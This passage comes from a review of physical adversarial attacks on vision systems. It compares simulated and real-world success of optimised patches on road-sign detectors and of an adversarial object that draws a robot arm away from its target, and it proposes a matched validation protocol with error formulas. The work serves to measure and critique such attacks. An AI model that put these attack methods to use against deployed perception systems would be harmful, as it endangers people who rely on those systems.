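At the shortest distance, plain squares had nearly three quarters of the optimised patches' effect. At 0.45 metres and beyond, they matched or exceeded it. Most of the drop therefore comes from covering part of the sign.

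The scores are average confidences, so they don't show how often the detector failed to detect the sign. At 0.30 metres, the large patches left an average confidence of about 0.43, which is above a detection threshold of 0.25 but below one of 0.5. D’Urso and colleagues also give no simulator results for the same patches, so their study tests the attack physically but doesn't measure a sim-to-real gap.

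### A robot arm that reaches for the wrong object

*Beyond the Patch* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) makes the gap easier to measure because it tests the same task in simulation and in the physical world. A robot arm with a camera on its wrist has to reach a target, such as a soup can, while a nearby adversarial object is meant to attract the arm instead. As in much of the CARLA work, a differentiable renderer drew the object while the simulator drew everything else, and the lighting varied during optimisation.

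The physical test had 30 trials for each object, combining five starting positions of the arm with six placements of the object. The target was a soup can in setting A and a cube in setting B. The table shows how often the arm went to the adversarial object.

| Setting and object | Simulation | Physical | 95% range, physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, cube | 71.6% | 18 of 30 (60%) | 42–75% |
| A, cylinder | 76.2% | 22 of 30 (73%) | 56–86% |
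| B, cube | 72.8% | 15 of 30 (50%) | 33–67% |
| B, cylinder | 75.4% | 16 of 30 (53%) | 36–70% |

The physical results are compatible with the simulated ones in setting A but clearly lower in setting B, by about 22 points for both objects. Lee and colleagues attribute the loss to light, shadows and printing quality. But they printed the objects for both settings, so printing doesn't easily explain why the average gap was three times as large in B as in A.

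Light had a bigger effect in the physical tests than in simulation. Dimming the simulated light lowered the rate from 79% to 68%. On the real robot, changing light from a monitor lowered it to 37% in setting A and 33% in setting B. The simulated test included brighter and dimmer light but apparently not light that changed during the movement. The study gives no physical results for an object with an ordinary or random texture, so it's unclear how often the arm would have gone to any colourful object in the same place.

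### Why a few successful trials don't validate a grid

Physical demonstrations usually test a handful of positions, often ones where the attack works. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) criticises this practice because isolated successes don't show where a patch stops working. *When Robots Obey the Patch* concludes from three successful trials that the position of its patch doesn't matter. An attack that works only 37% of the time would still succeed in all three trials about one time in 20.

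Agreement with photographs from one part of the factor grid supports the simulator only for similar conditions, however many photographs there are. In the comparison of renders and photographs, the overlay was within 2 points of the real patch from 1 to 3 metres away at 15 to 45 degrees. A team that had taken 500 photographs in that range would have judged the overlay accurate and trusted it up close, where it was wrong by 60 points.

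### A matched test

A better validation would choose the physical positions from the whole grid before anyone knows where the attack works. For example, ten places, three distances, four azimuths and two kinds of light would give 240 camera setups, or 720 photographs with ordinary, random and adversarial surfaces. Rigid panels that bolt onto a sign or a car door make this practical because they take a minute to swap, while a full wrap takes hours. Some researchers show patches on a screen, which is faster still, but this leaves out printing and, because a screen gives off its own light, most of the effect of daylight.

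At every position, the camera stays on its tripod with fixed exposure while the crew swaps the panels. A grey card in the picture shows whether the light has changed. The crew photographs the ordinary surface again at the end, and comparing the detector's output on the two photographs of that surface shows how much it varies when nothing has changed.

The simulator then renders all 720 views from the measured camera positions, with the sun correctly positioned. The team should freeze the simulator's settings, the detector and the confidence threshold before scoring the photographs, so that they can't adjust the renders until the results agree. If adjustment is necessary, they can use five of the places for it and keep the other five for the test.

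The most useful result is the error in the effect of the optimisation, calculated separately for each distance or other group B:

error(B) = [ASR_adv − ASR_random] in renders − [ASR_adv − ASR_random] in photographs

This would expose a simulator that gets the total right for the wrong reason, for example because it exaggerates the effect of any strange surface. The team should also publish how many pairs agree, since opposite errors can't cancel out in that count.

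How precise would the comparison be? For a single surface, if a share q of n independent pairs disagree and the disagreements go about equally in both directions, the 95% margin of error for the difference in ASR is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(q/n)

Each distance has 80 pairs per surface. If 20% of them disagree, the margin of error is about 10 points, small enough to detect the 17-point error at long range in the rebuilt scenes. A single combination of distance, azimuth and light has only ten pairs and a margin of 28 points, so the test could validate each distance as a whole but not each combination. The real margins are wider because photographs from the same place aren't independent and the error formula compares the difference between two surfaces.

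If a gap appears, the team can look for its cause by making the renders more realistic one step at a time and scoring each set:

| Images | What the change from the row above measures |
|---|---|
| Ordinary render | – |
| Colours measured from the printed panel | Printing |
| Measured light and gloss added | Light and surface reflection |
| The camera's blur, noise and processing added | Lens, sensor and software |
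| Photographs | Scene content and everything still missing |

The order of the steps affects the result, because gloss matters more in bright light and clipping depends on both gloss and brightness. The ordinary surface should go through the same steps. If the detector finds the ordinary car in 95% of the photographs but only 80% of the most realistic renders, the adversarial pattern doesn't cause all of the gap between photographs and renders.
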